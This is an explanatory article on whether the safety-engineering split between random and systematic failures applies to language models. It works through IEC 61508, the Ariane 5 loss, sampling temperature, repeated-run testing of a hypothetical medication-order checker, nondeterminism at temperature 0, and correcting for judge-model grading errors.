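# Separating random from systematic failures in language model assurance

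## Random and systematic failures, and how a language model produces an answer

Safety engineering, which tries to keep technical systems from harming people, divides failures into two classes. A random failure happens because hardware wears out or breaks. A systematic failure happens because of a remaining mistake in how the system was specified, designed, built or operated. Engineers estimate how often random failures will occur and install backup parts to guard against them. To prevent systematic failures, they have to find the mistake and change the design. A large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, is hard to classify this way. Nothing in it wears out, so its mistakes look like design mistakes, but chance affects every word of its output, and it can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong a few minutes later.

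This awkwardness matters to anyone judging whether such a model is safe enough to use. In an invented example, a hospital sends every medication order to a language model, together with the patient's age, weight, kidney function and current drugs. The model either accepts the order or flags it for a pharmacist, and it fails when that decision is wrong. Accepting a harmful order is what safety engineers call a dangerous failure, because the protection was absent when it was needed. Flagging a sound order is a "safe" failure, which takes up some of a pharmacist's time.

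### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish a failure from the error and the fault that lead to it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error.

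A hand-written dose checker illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. A programmer enters 40 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug whose real maximum is 4 mg. That is the fault, and it can lie dormant for months while doctors order 2 or 3 mg, which the program correctly accepts. Then an order for 12 mg arrives. The program compares 12 with 40 and stores the result "within limit", which is the error. If a separate rule about body weight flags the order anyway, the error does no harm and probably goes unnoticed. Otherwise the program accepts the order, which is the failure. The program's failure is in turn a fault in the hospital's dispensing process, where the resulting failure is an overdose. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that is itself wrong, as would happen here if the 40 came from the hospital's written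 requirements.

The meaning of "fault" varies. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, follows an international vocabulary in which a failure is an event and a fault is the state of the item afterwards. For software, it is more useful to call the cause of a failure the fault, because the wrong 40 was in the code long before anything failed.

### The two classes in IEC 61508

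The usual reference for the two classes is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. Part 4 of the current edition, published in April 2010, defines both (IEC, 2010). Voting on a third edition closed on November 13, 2026, and the changes listed in IEC (2026) include classes of software technology related to artificial intelligence, along with clarifications to existing definitions. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

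Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, reproduces that wording with its notes. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time", and its source is "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". Suppose a relay, which is an electrically operated switch, cuts the power to an infusion pump when the patient has had the full dose. Each operation burns the contacts a little, until they weld together and the relay can no longer stop the pump. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but someone who maintains 1,000 of them, with a failure rate of one per 100,000 hours of service per relay, can expect about ten failures in the next 1,000 hours. The notes explain that parts vary in manufacture and degrade through many mechanisms at different speeds, so equipment with many parts fails at predictable rates but at unpredictable times.

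The word "random" has a narrower meaning here than in probability theory. The standard uses it only in the phrase "random hardware failure", which, according to Ladkin, "means that your kit breaks."

A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and the only way to eliminate it is to modify the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, has the same definition. The 40 mg threshold fits it exactly. Unless some other rule steps in, the program accepts every order above 4 mg and up to 40 mg, every time and on every computer, until somebody edits the number. Three of the notes will matter for language models:

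- Repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place.
- An engineer can bring the failure on by simulating its cause, here by typing in an order for 12 mg.
- Any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure is systematic. There is no third class.

This division shapes most of the practical work, though not all engineers accept it. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, found both definitions mystifying.

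For the relay, that work starts from a failure rate, say one failure to open in 1,000 demands. An engineer can wire a second relay of the same type in series, so that either one can cut the power. If the two fail independently, both will fail on about one demand in a million. When a relay wears out, a technician replaces it with a new one of the same type, and the protection is as good as before.

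None of these measures corrects the threshold. A second computer running the same program accepts the same 12 mg order, and reinstalling the program restores the same threshold of 40. According to the notes in IEC 61508, engineers also cannot accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. Developers therefore concentrate on preventing and removing mistakes during development. Avižienis and colleagues describe programming languages that rule out some mistakes, inspection and testing to find others, and records of past faults that developers use to change the process that allowed them. After each correction, the developers test again in case the repair broke something else. Another defence is design diversity, in which separate channels perform the same function using separately produced designs, in the hope that their mistakes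 will differ.

Field data seldom separate random from systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that the failure rates manufacturers report cover mainly random hardware failures, while users also experience systematic failures, some of which recur because nobody properly corrected the cause. Users often see higher failure rates than manufacturers suggest.

### Common-cause failure

The one-in-a-million figure for the two relays assumed that they fail independently. A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts together from one shared cause, and Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. The shared cause might be a flooded cabinet for relays, and for identical copies of a program it is any fault in the program. Lundteigen and Rausand state that a systematic fault present in every channel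 will produce a common-cause failure under similar triggering conditions.

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, the units that measured the launcher's attitude and movements. They had identical hardware and software, and one was on standby in case the active one failed. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine in it, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4 had, so the number was too large. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason in the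 next 72-millisecond cycle. With no working unit to switch to, the on-board computer interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection.

Each unit stopped because its specification required the processor to shut down after any software exception, even though the hardware was not broken. The board attributed that rule to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down one unit and handing over to its twin makes sense when a part in that unit has broken, but here the twin had the same problem.

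Avižienis and colleagues write that identical channels are suitable against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Channels need different designs to protect against "solid" design faults, which engineers can reliably reproduce. But many of the faults left in large programs are "elusive". They depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and may not recur on a second attempt. Returning to an earlier state and retrying with the same design has proved adequate for these faults. Repetition can therefore work against some design faults, provided that conditions change between attempts.

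The analysis of failures goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the medication checker, the stated use might be adult wards with a pharmacist on duty to review what the model flags. The evidence needed depends on whether a failure is random or systematic. For random failures in a relay, it is a failure rate and a calculation about redundancy. For systematic failures in a program, it has traditionally been an account of how the developers built and tested the program, although IEC 61508 also sets numerical targets, called safety integrity levels. An assessor who treats a systematic failure as random can repeat the Ariane mistake in the safety case by multiplying the small failure probabilities of copies that share a fault, as if they failed independently.

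### From weights to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets. The weights normally stay fixed once the developer releases a version of the model.

To answer, the model takes in the whole text so far: the hospital's instructions, the patient's details and the order. It uses its weights to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

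Temperature is a setting that the operator applies to the scores before the softmax. If z(v) is the score of token v and T is the temperature, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. As Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, explain, a temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that were likely already, and a temperature above 1 moves it towards rare ones. Very flat distributions make the text incoherent and very peaked ones make it repetitive.

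Suppose a model checks a child's medication order that contains an overdose, so the correct verdict is "flag". The model gives its verdict in a single token, and at temperature 1 "flag" has probability 0.8 and "accept" has probability 0.2, which is odds of four to one. Dividing the scores by the temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5, the odds become sixteen to one, and the model accepts the overdose about 6% of the time. At temperature 2, the odds fall to two to one, and the model accepts it a third of the time. At temperature 0, the software by convention picks the most likely token instead of sampling, so in principle the verdict is "flag" on every run.

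A lower temperature makes the model choose its more probable answer more consistently, even when that answer is wrong, so it is not necessarily safer. Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 for another overdose. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of failure to about 69%, and at temperature 0 the model accepts that order every time.

Most answers are longer than one token, and each token drawn becomes part of the input to the next step. If the model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, drawing "pounds" instead of "kilograms" for the child's weight early on can change everything after it. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it.

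### The chance of failure on one input

The probability that the model fails on input x, written p(x), is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers to x that count as failures. It applies to repeated runs with the weights, instructions, temperature and surrounding software held fixed. For the child's overdose at temperature 1, p(x) is 0.2. For the hand-written dose checker, p(x) is always either 0 or 1. It is 1 for a 12 mg order and 0 for a 3 mg order.

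How often the system fails in service also depends on which inputs it receives. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. If q(x) is the share of input x in that distribution, the overall probability of failure is the sum of q(x)p(x) over all inputs. Suppose p(x) is 0.001 for every adult's order and 0.2 for every child's. The model then gives about 3 wrong verdicts per 1,000 orders in a hospital where 1% of orders are for children, but the same model gives 200 per 1,000 in a children's hospital. Ariane 5 involved a similar change, with nearly the same software used on a different trajectory. Avižienis and colleagues therefore ask that tests meant to measure dependability draw their inputs from a profile representative of the operational one.

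In conventional software, most of the chance comes from the operational profile. Lundteigen and Rausand allow that a systematic failure may be called random in its timing if its triggering condition arises at random, but the fault causes a failure every time the condition is present. A language model has a second source of chance, inside the system. Its weights are a design for engineering purposes, since every copy has the same ones, they do not degrade, and reinstalling them repairs nothing. A wrong verdict from sound hardware can only be a systematic failure under the notes in IEC 61508. Yet if an assessor resubmits the identical order to reproduce the model's acceptance of the child's overdose, the model will flag it four times out of five.

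## Whether the distinction applies to language models

The assessor still has to classify that failure as random or systematic, because the class determines which evidence and remedies count. Some engineers hold that all software failures are systematic, including AI failures. Others agree that the faults are systematic but treat the failures as a random process. Two specialists in railway safety would count an AI component's errors against the allowance for random failures, and some newer standards work puts AI in a category of its own.

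### All software failures are systematic

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to AI researchers borrowing methods from hardware safety. One such method is failure modes and effects analysis, in which an engineer lists the ways each part can fail and works out how each failure would affect the system. This suits hardware such as relays, because engineers know what a relay should do, how long one lasts on average and how long it takes to replace. Software has no comparable figures, since its failures come from its design. Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is infeasible and does nothing to uncover the design problem. An analysis of parts also misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

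Khlaaf treats the randomness of machine-learning models as one more reason why nobody can quantify their failures as engineers do for control systems. Developers of critical software usually use static analysis, which examines code without running it, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification. Neither method carries over to a trained model, because its design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

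The proposed alternative starts from an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For the medication checker, this would specify the wards, the kinds of patient and the pharmacist's role, and the assessor would look for hazards within those limits. The scheme then ranks each hazard by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. One illustrative entry, for biased output from a language model, puts the likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf leaves the method of finding such likelihoods to later research. So even this position needs a probability that something will go wrong, although it rules out the hardware engineer's way of getting one.

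### A random process with systematic faults

Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University London, has argued since the 1980s that probabilities apply to software. Littlewood restated the argument in March 2015 in a message to a system safety mailing list. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Ricque, 2015) reproduces the message and disputes it.

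Littlewood accepts that software fails systematically, in the sense that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances recur, but it is uncertain when they will recur. Suppose the hospital using the dose checker with the wrong 40 mg threshold places 400 orders a week for the drug. If one order in 2,000 is above 4 mg but not above 40 mg, and no other rule catches it, the checker accepts an overdose about once every five weeks, though nobody can predict in which week. All the randomness comes from the orders, not the program. Littlewood concludes that the measures hardware engineers use, such as a failure rate or a probability of failure on demand, suit software too, although the mechanism of failure is different.

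The message defended a paper that Littlewood wrote with Ladkin about an annex to IEC 61508. The annex treats software that acts on demand as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each end in success or failure, with the same probability of failure every time. Littlewood and Ladkin set out what a user would have to establish before relying on this model, and did not claim that all software fits it.

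Ricque, a program manager at the defense company Sagem, replied that a failure has only three possible causes: the program does not do what the specification requires, the specification did not foresee the input, or something happened in the hardware. A single probability does merge all three, and a developer who has to repair something needs to know which it was. But the patient's risk depends on the total probability, so Ricque's objection does not show that the total is meaningless.

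Daniels and Tudor (2022) make a more damaging objection in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They accept that each run ends in success or failure but deny that the probability of failure stays the same from run to run. In one of their examples, a program works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail the next time, because its 16-bit counter returns to zero and causes a wrong output. Another program mishandles February 29. If it started on March 1, 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, through February 28, 2020, and fail the next day. In both cases, a long record of success is poor evidence of reliability because the conditions that cause the failure have not yet occurred.

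Daniels and Tudor allow some exceptions, such as a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. A language model that checks each order in a fresh session is close to this exception. Its weights do not change between orders, and it has no counter to overflow. If the orders also arrive independently from a fixed operational profile, each new order has the same overall probability of failure, even though p(x) varies greatly among them. But the leap-year example still applies, because a new drug or ward can bring orders unlike any in the record. If the hospital's software copies earlier orders into the text that the model reads, one order can also affect the verdict on the next.

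Daniels and Tudor instead want better requirements and, wherever practicable, formal proof, backed up by testing. They point out that the aviation standard DO-178C rejects failure rates for software. Nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the standard's predecessor and failed to implement its requirements. This record is impressive evidence for careful development, but it offers little help with a language model, because developers have neither a complete written requirement for the model nor a proof that its weights meet one.

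### A share of the budget for random failures

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) treat training as a form of statistical estimation. Training fits a model to a sample of data, so the result depends partly on which data were in the sample. The trained model will make errors with some probability. IEC 61508 limits the probability of dangerous failure for each safety integrity level, and Braband and Schäbe propose reserving part of that limit for the AI.

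Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. The measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, and the system calls an object "left" if its measurement is no higher than a cut-off z. Suppose the dangerous error is to call a left object "right". Its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cut-off 1.96 standard deviations above the mean gives α = 0.025. The developer has only estimates of m and σ, however, and therefore uses pessimistic bounds for both. If each bound has a probability γ of being too optimistic, the total to charge is α + 2γ.

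At the lowest safety integrity level, the probability of failure on demand must not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI, and they divide the AI's share into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

A working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other companies also locates the randomness in learning. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, call learning-based algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones essentially deterministic. They trace a trained model's error to three sources:

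- The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right function.
- The training data are only a sample of the possible inputs.
- The training procedure may stop short of the best available solution.

All of these errors are set by the time training ends. After that, the classifier in the example and every copy of it always sort the same measurement the same way. Its failures in service look random only because nobody knows which object will arrive next, as Littlewood said of ordinary programs. An assessor who treats 0.05 like a relay's failure rate would therefore underestimate how often two copies fail together. Two independent relays would both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but two copies of the classifier given the same measurement both fail with probability 0.05.

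The γ in the budget expresses doubt about the estimates, so it is not a failure rate either. Braband and Schäbe interpret it in Bayesian terms, as a degree of belief. If the bounds turn out to be too optimistic, the system is worse than claimed every day it is in service, not just on 1.25% of days.

Still, the proposal is a reasonable way to count failures. An overdose does the same harm whether a broken computer or a wrong verdict let it through, so one limit can cover both. A language model that samples its answers also fits the description "random behavior of the software itself" better than the left-right classifier does, because its randomness continues after training. But including wrong verdicts in the budget does not justify hardware remedies for them. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic, and for critical uses they suggest a simpler conventional system that checks the AI's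 dangerous decisions and blocks them. In the hospital, this could be a program with fixed maximum doses, provided that someone has entered them correctly.

### A category for AI

The most explicit third class comes from a car industry specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024). ISO's summary of its scope lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". The specification handles malfunctions by adapting ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508. For "functional insufficiencies" it extends ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a function does what its designers intended but does not perform well enough.

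This describes the medication checker fairly well. The model is not good enough at recognizing certain overdoses, but its weights contain no error like the mistyped 40 that a programmer could point to. An assessor can record this weakness as an insufficiency without claiming to have found a mistake.

Putzer and Wozniak call AI a "third kind of technology", beside hardware and software, in their October 2020 white paper *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*. Their work fed into VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German set of rules for autonomous systems. They argue that an assessor can trace each unit of ordinary code to the stated requirement it was written to meet, but that this is impossible for a neural network because it receives its requirements only implicitly, through the training data. They therefore want a separate development template for each kind of AI. The developer would deliver the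 finished component with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", a value showing how much trust in the component the methods and measurements justify. They leave the detailed definition to later papers. Braband and Schäbe had already criticized Putzer's earlier proposal of a hazard rate for AI, λ_AI, for lacking a concise definition.

Both proposals help with planning the development work, but an assessor cannot use either to determine whether the model will accept the same overdose order again. An insufficient model may fail on an order every time or once in a thousand runs, and the two cases need different tests and defenses.

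### The definitions applied to one order

Suppose a doctor orders a drug for an adult with failing kidneys. The dose is too high for this patient, and the model accepts the order in 30% of runs, so p(x) is 0.3. The definitions in IEC 61508 apply to this case as follows, with the worn relay and the mistyped threshold for comparison.

| Question | Welded relay | 40 mg threshold | Model with p(x) = 0.3 |
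|---|---|---|---|
| Has any hardware degraded? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the cause lie in the design? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a fresh copy of the same design cure it? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the failure return under the same conditions? | Yes, until someone replaces the relay | Every time | In 30% of runs |

The failure cannot be a random hardware failure. It comes at unpredictable moments, but nothing has worn out, and the ten-thousandth run is no more likely to fail than the first. It fits most of the definition of a systematic failure, because the 30% changes only when someone changes the weights, the instructions, the temperature or the surrounding software.

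The requirement that a systematic failure be related "in a deterministic way" to its cause is hard to meet here, because the same weights and the same order for the kidney patient produce the correct verdict in 70% of runs. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, reproduces another IEC definition that is even harder to satisfy. Under that definition, a systematic failure "consistently occurs under particular conditions", and an engineer can reproduce it by deliberately applying the same conditions. Rerunning the kidney patient's order reproduces the failure rate, but not necessarily a failure in any given run.

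The word "eliminate" is also a problem, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. At any temperature above zero, the model therefore has some chance of accepting any overdose, unless the software discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. Retraining might reduce p(x) from 0.3 to 0.0001, a great improvement, but it would not eliminate the failure. To eliminate it, the developer needs a deterministic safeguard, such as a fixed rule that overrides the model.

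Conventional software has a partial precedent in the race condition, which Khlaaf gives as an example of a systematic failure. In a race condition, two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) wrongly use the same stored value at the same moment. Whether this does any harm can depend on which thread gets there first, so the same input may be processed correctly on one run and fail on the next. Engineers can keep race conditions in the systematic class by counting the timing among the circumstances. One could count a language model's random draws in the same way, which would make its failures deterministic again. But "deterministic" would then exclude very little, because with enough physical detail the welding of a relay's contacts is deterministic too. Relay failures are classed as random because the hardware degrades, not because they lack causes.

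Littlewood's argument assumed that a failure always recurs under identical circumstances. This is false for a language model if "circumstances" means the weights, settings and input. The conclusion still holds, because token sampling only adds a second source of chance to the one already present in which inputs arrive.

If each order goes through once, the two sources of failure look the same in the hospital's records. A checker that always fails on 1% of orders and one that fails in a tenth of runs on 10% of orders both give, on average, one wrong verdict per 100 orders. They differ only when somebody resubmits an order the checker got wrong, since the first checker is certain to repeat its mistake and the second has a one-in-ten chance of doing so.

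The most defensible reading is that p(x) is a systematic property of the model and each verdict is a random outcome. Like the 40 mg threshold, p(x) changes only when somebody modifies the system. IEC 61508 classifies failures, not probabilities, so this reading does not create a new class under the standard. An assessor working to that standard should still record the accepted overdose as a systematic failure and report p(x) alongside it. The one real weakness of this reading is that the value of p(x) depends on what the tester holds fixed.

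### Fixing the random seed

The software that draws the tokens normally uses a pseudorandom number generator, a calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. With the same seed, the same order and an otherwise identical computation, the model gives the same answer every time. If the tester treats the seed as one of the fixed conditions, p(x) becomes 0 or 1, and Littlewood's premise is true again.

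If the hospital records the seed with each verdict, a developer can investigate a failure by replaying the run in which the model accepted the overdose. But fixing the seed does not make the model safer. About 300 of every 1,000 seeds lead the model to accept the kidney patient's order, so a hospital that picks one seed and keeps it has about a 30% chance of picking one that makes the model accept that order every time.

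A fixed seed can also make failures on different orders occur together. Suppose the verdict is a single token, and the software restarts the generator with the same seed for every order. The software then draws the same number between 0 and 1 each time. Say it chooses "accept" when this number is greater than 1 minus the probability of "accept". If the number is 0.95, the model accepts every overdose for which the probability of "accept" is above 0.05. If it is 0.5, the model accepts only those above 0.5. Averaged over all seeds, the failure rate is the same as with fresh draws, but in any one hospital a single arbitrary number decides the verdict on every doubtful order, so the seed is a common cause of failure. To estimate p(x) for a system that samples afresh in service, testers should vary the seed between runs.

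### The state of the standards

An assessor cannot yet look up whether the distinction applies to language models. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to connect AI with functional safety. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it as a project in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for part 1 from the German standards body DIN, that part covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. The hospital would have both if it put fixed dose limits behind the model.

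The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC put the draft of part 4, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), to a vote in February 2025, and registered the final text of part 2 for formal approval on May 29, 2026. Voting has now closed, but the third edition is still awaiting publication, so the 2010 edition remains in force. The new edition revises the annex that Littlewood and Ladkin set out to clean up, with what IEC describes as new wording, explanations and examples.

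The revision sorts AI software into three technology classes, which correspond to those in an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. According to ISO, the class depends on the complexity of the problem and on how far existing standards can be used to show that the technology is safe enough. Class I is for AI that existing standards can handle. In the draft of part 1 posted by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to class I and, with the additional requirements of TS 22440, to class II. That clause does not list class III. A language model that judges medication orders is unlikely to belong to class I, so its assessor would need at least TS 22440. According to a note in the draft, safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. The hospital's computer could therefore have a good figure for random hardware failures, but that figure would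 not apply to the model running on it.

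## Running the same input many times

However the assessor classifies a failure, they can estimate p(x) by resampling, which means running the same model on the same input several times and comparing the outputs. Intermittent failures appear in only some of the repeats, while persistent failures appear in nearly all of them.

Suppose the hospital's orders fall into three groups. For 90% of them, p(x) is 0.01. For 8%, including the kidney patient's order, it is 0.30, and for the other 2% it is 0.95. The average failure rate is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.052, or 5.2%. The assessor knows none of these numbers, and so draws 1,000 orders from the operational profile and runs each one 20 times. If the sample has the same proportions as the profile, the expected results are:

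| p(x) | Orders | Failures in 20,000 runs | Orders with no failure in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 900 | 180 | 736 |
| 0.30 | 80 | 480 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 380 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,040 | 736 |

An order in the middle group typically fails about 6 times out of 20, and one in the last group about 19 times. With a single run per order, the assessor would expect 52 failures and could not tell which of them would recur. The model would also get 56 of the 80 orders in the middle group right, and nothing would mark them as risky.

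### The procedure

The assessor first writes down what counts as a failure. For the medication checker, pharmacists can agree on the correct verdict for each order in advance, and any other verdict is a failure. The assessor should count dangerous and "safe" failures separately. The definition also has to cover runs that time out or produce a garbled answer. If the hospital's software sends the orders from those runs to a pharmacist, the runs count as flags.

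Next, the assessor fixes the model version, the system prompt (the hospital's standing instructions), any tools such as a drug database, the temperature and the surrounding software, so that only the random draws vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as practical.

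A customer cannot freeze everything about a model that runs on another company's servers, but can keep a record of the calls. For five hosted models, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists the time of the calls, the model name requested and the name returned. It lists the default sampling settings as unknown because the providers did not disclose them. One returned name was "mistral-large-latest", which could refer to a different version a month later.

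Each repeat has to be a fresh run in a new session that contains no earlier orders or verdicts. Some software stores answers and returns the stored copy for identical requests, so 20 repeats may contain only one fresh answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) checked for duplicates and found 100 separate samples for every combination of prompt and temperature. The assessor should also spread the repeats over busy and quiet hours, because server conditions can affect many runs at once. All the lottery calls took place within about three minutes.

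Finally, the assessor counts the failures and reports the estimated failure rate with a confidence interval. Six failures in 20 runs give an estimate of 30%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of 12% to 54%. Sixty failures in 200 runs give the same estimate, but the interval narrows to 24% to 37%. These intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the assessor chose the number of runs in advance. An assessor who stops as soon as the results look good will get an estimate that is too low.

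### What a clean record can hide

If an order has failure probability p, the chance of n correct runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 20, this bound is 0.139, so an order with no failures in 20 runs could still get a wrong verdict about one time in seven. After three clean runs, a common number in benchmarks, p(x) could still be as high as 63%, and after five, 45%. The assessor needs 299 clean runs to bring the bound below 1% and almost 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. Once n is above about 20, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound.

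The 14% bound is an upper limit on p(x), not an estimate of it. Nearly all of the 736 clean orders in the example have a p(x) of only 0.01, but the assessor could not learn that from any one order's 20 runs. Shorter tests miss more of the dangerous orders. With five runs per order, about 13 of the 80 orders with a p(x) of 0.30 would show no failure.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

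Although the software draws nothing at random at temperature 0, repeated runs on a shared server often give different outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer that starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

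To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the graphics chip splits up the long sums inside the model, so the same medication order can get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the software picks.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead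 of 26 to produce 1,000 answers in a test on a smaller model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such kernels.

Batching changes a model's preferred token only when the top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small model preferred at 32,640 steps when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 steps, and at all of them the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Nothing changed when they reran the texts alone.

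They also found that a system can look deterministic only because of the text length or batch size tested. With texts of 512 tokens, batching did not affect the gap between the top two scores at any batch size tested. With 384 tokens, it had no effect in batches of 32 but changed the gap at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16. An assessor who tests only one text length could miss the problem.

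Small differences matter more when the model reasons at length before it answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues recommend either doing several runs with random sampling and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature 0.

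A safety assessment should test the checker at the settings the hospital will use. Suppose the hospital runs it at temperature 1 and the verdict is a single token, "accept" or "flag". At temperature 0, ignoring rounding, the model would get the first two groups of orders right every time and the last group wrong every time. An assessor who tested at temperature 0 would report a failure rate of 2% instead of 5.2%, and would see no failures among the 80 orders that cause almost half of the failures in service.

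Rounding still has an effect above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities instead of the finished text and found that they varied most when they were between 0.1 and 0.9. The orders with a p(x) of 0.30 are in this range, so their p(x) will shift slightly with the load on the server. The assessor's estimate is therefore an average over the conditions during the test.

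A fixed seed does not remove this variation, because it controls the random draws but not the numerical effects of batching (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). A hospital that replays a failure from its recorded seed may get a different verdict unless the server's kernels give the same result for every batch size.

However, not every difference between answers is a failure. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the exact same input at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Those figures include any change of wording, even though two differently worded explanations can support the same verdict.

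### Errors by the grader

An assessor can easily check a verdict of "accept" or "flag" against the pharmacists' answer. Grading the model's written explanations as well means reading 20,000 of them, so assessors often give that job to another language model. The judge model's own mistakes can look like variability in the model under test.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. Let s be the probability that the judge marks a wrong answer as wrong, and c the probability that it marks a right answer as right. If the true failure rate is p, the expected observed rate is

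s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p).

If s is 0.90 and c is 0.95, a true failure rate of 5.2% appears as 9.4%. An order that the model always gets right seems to fail in 5% of runs, and one that it always gets wrong seems to succeed in 10%, so even a perfectly consistent model appears to fail intermittently. To recover the true rate, the assessor subtracts 1 − c from the observed rate and divides by s + c − 1. Here, that gives (0.0942 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.052. Lee and colleagues estimate s and c from a sample of answers that humans have also graded, and their interval allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the observed one.

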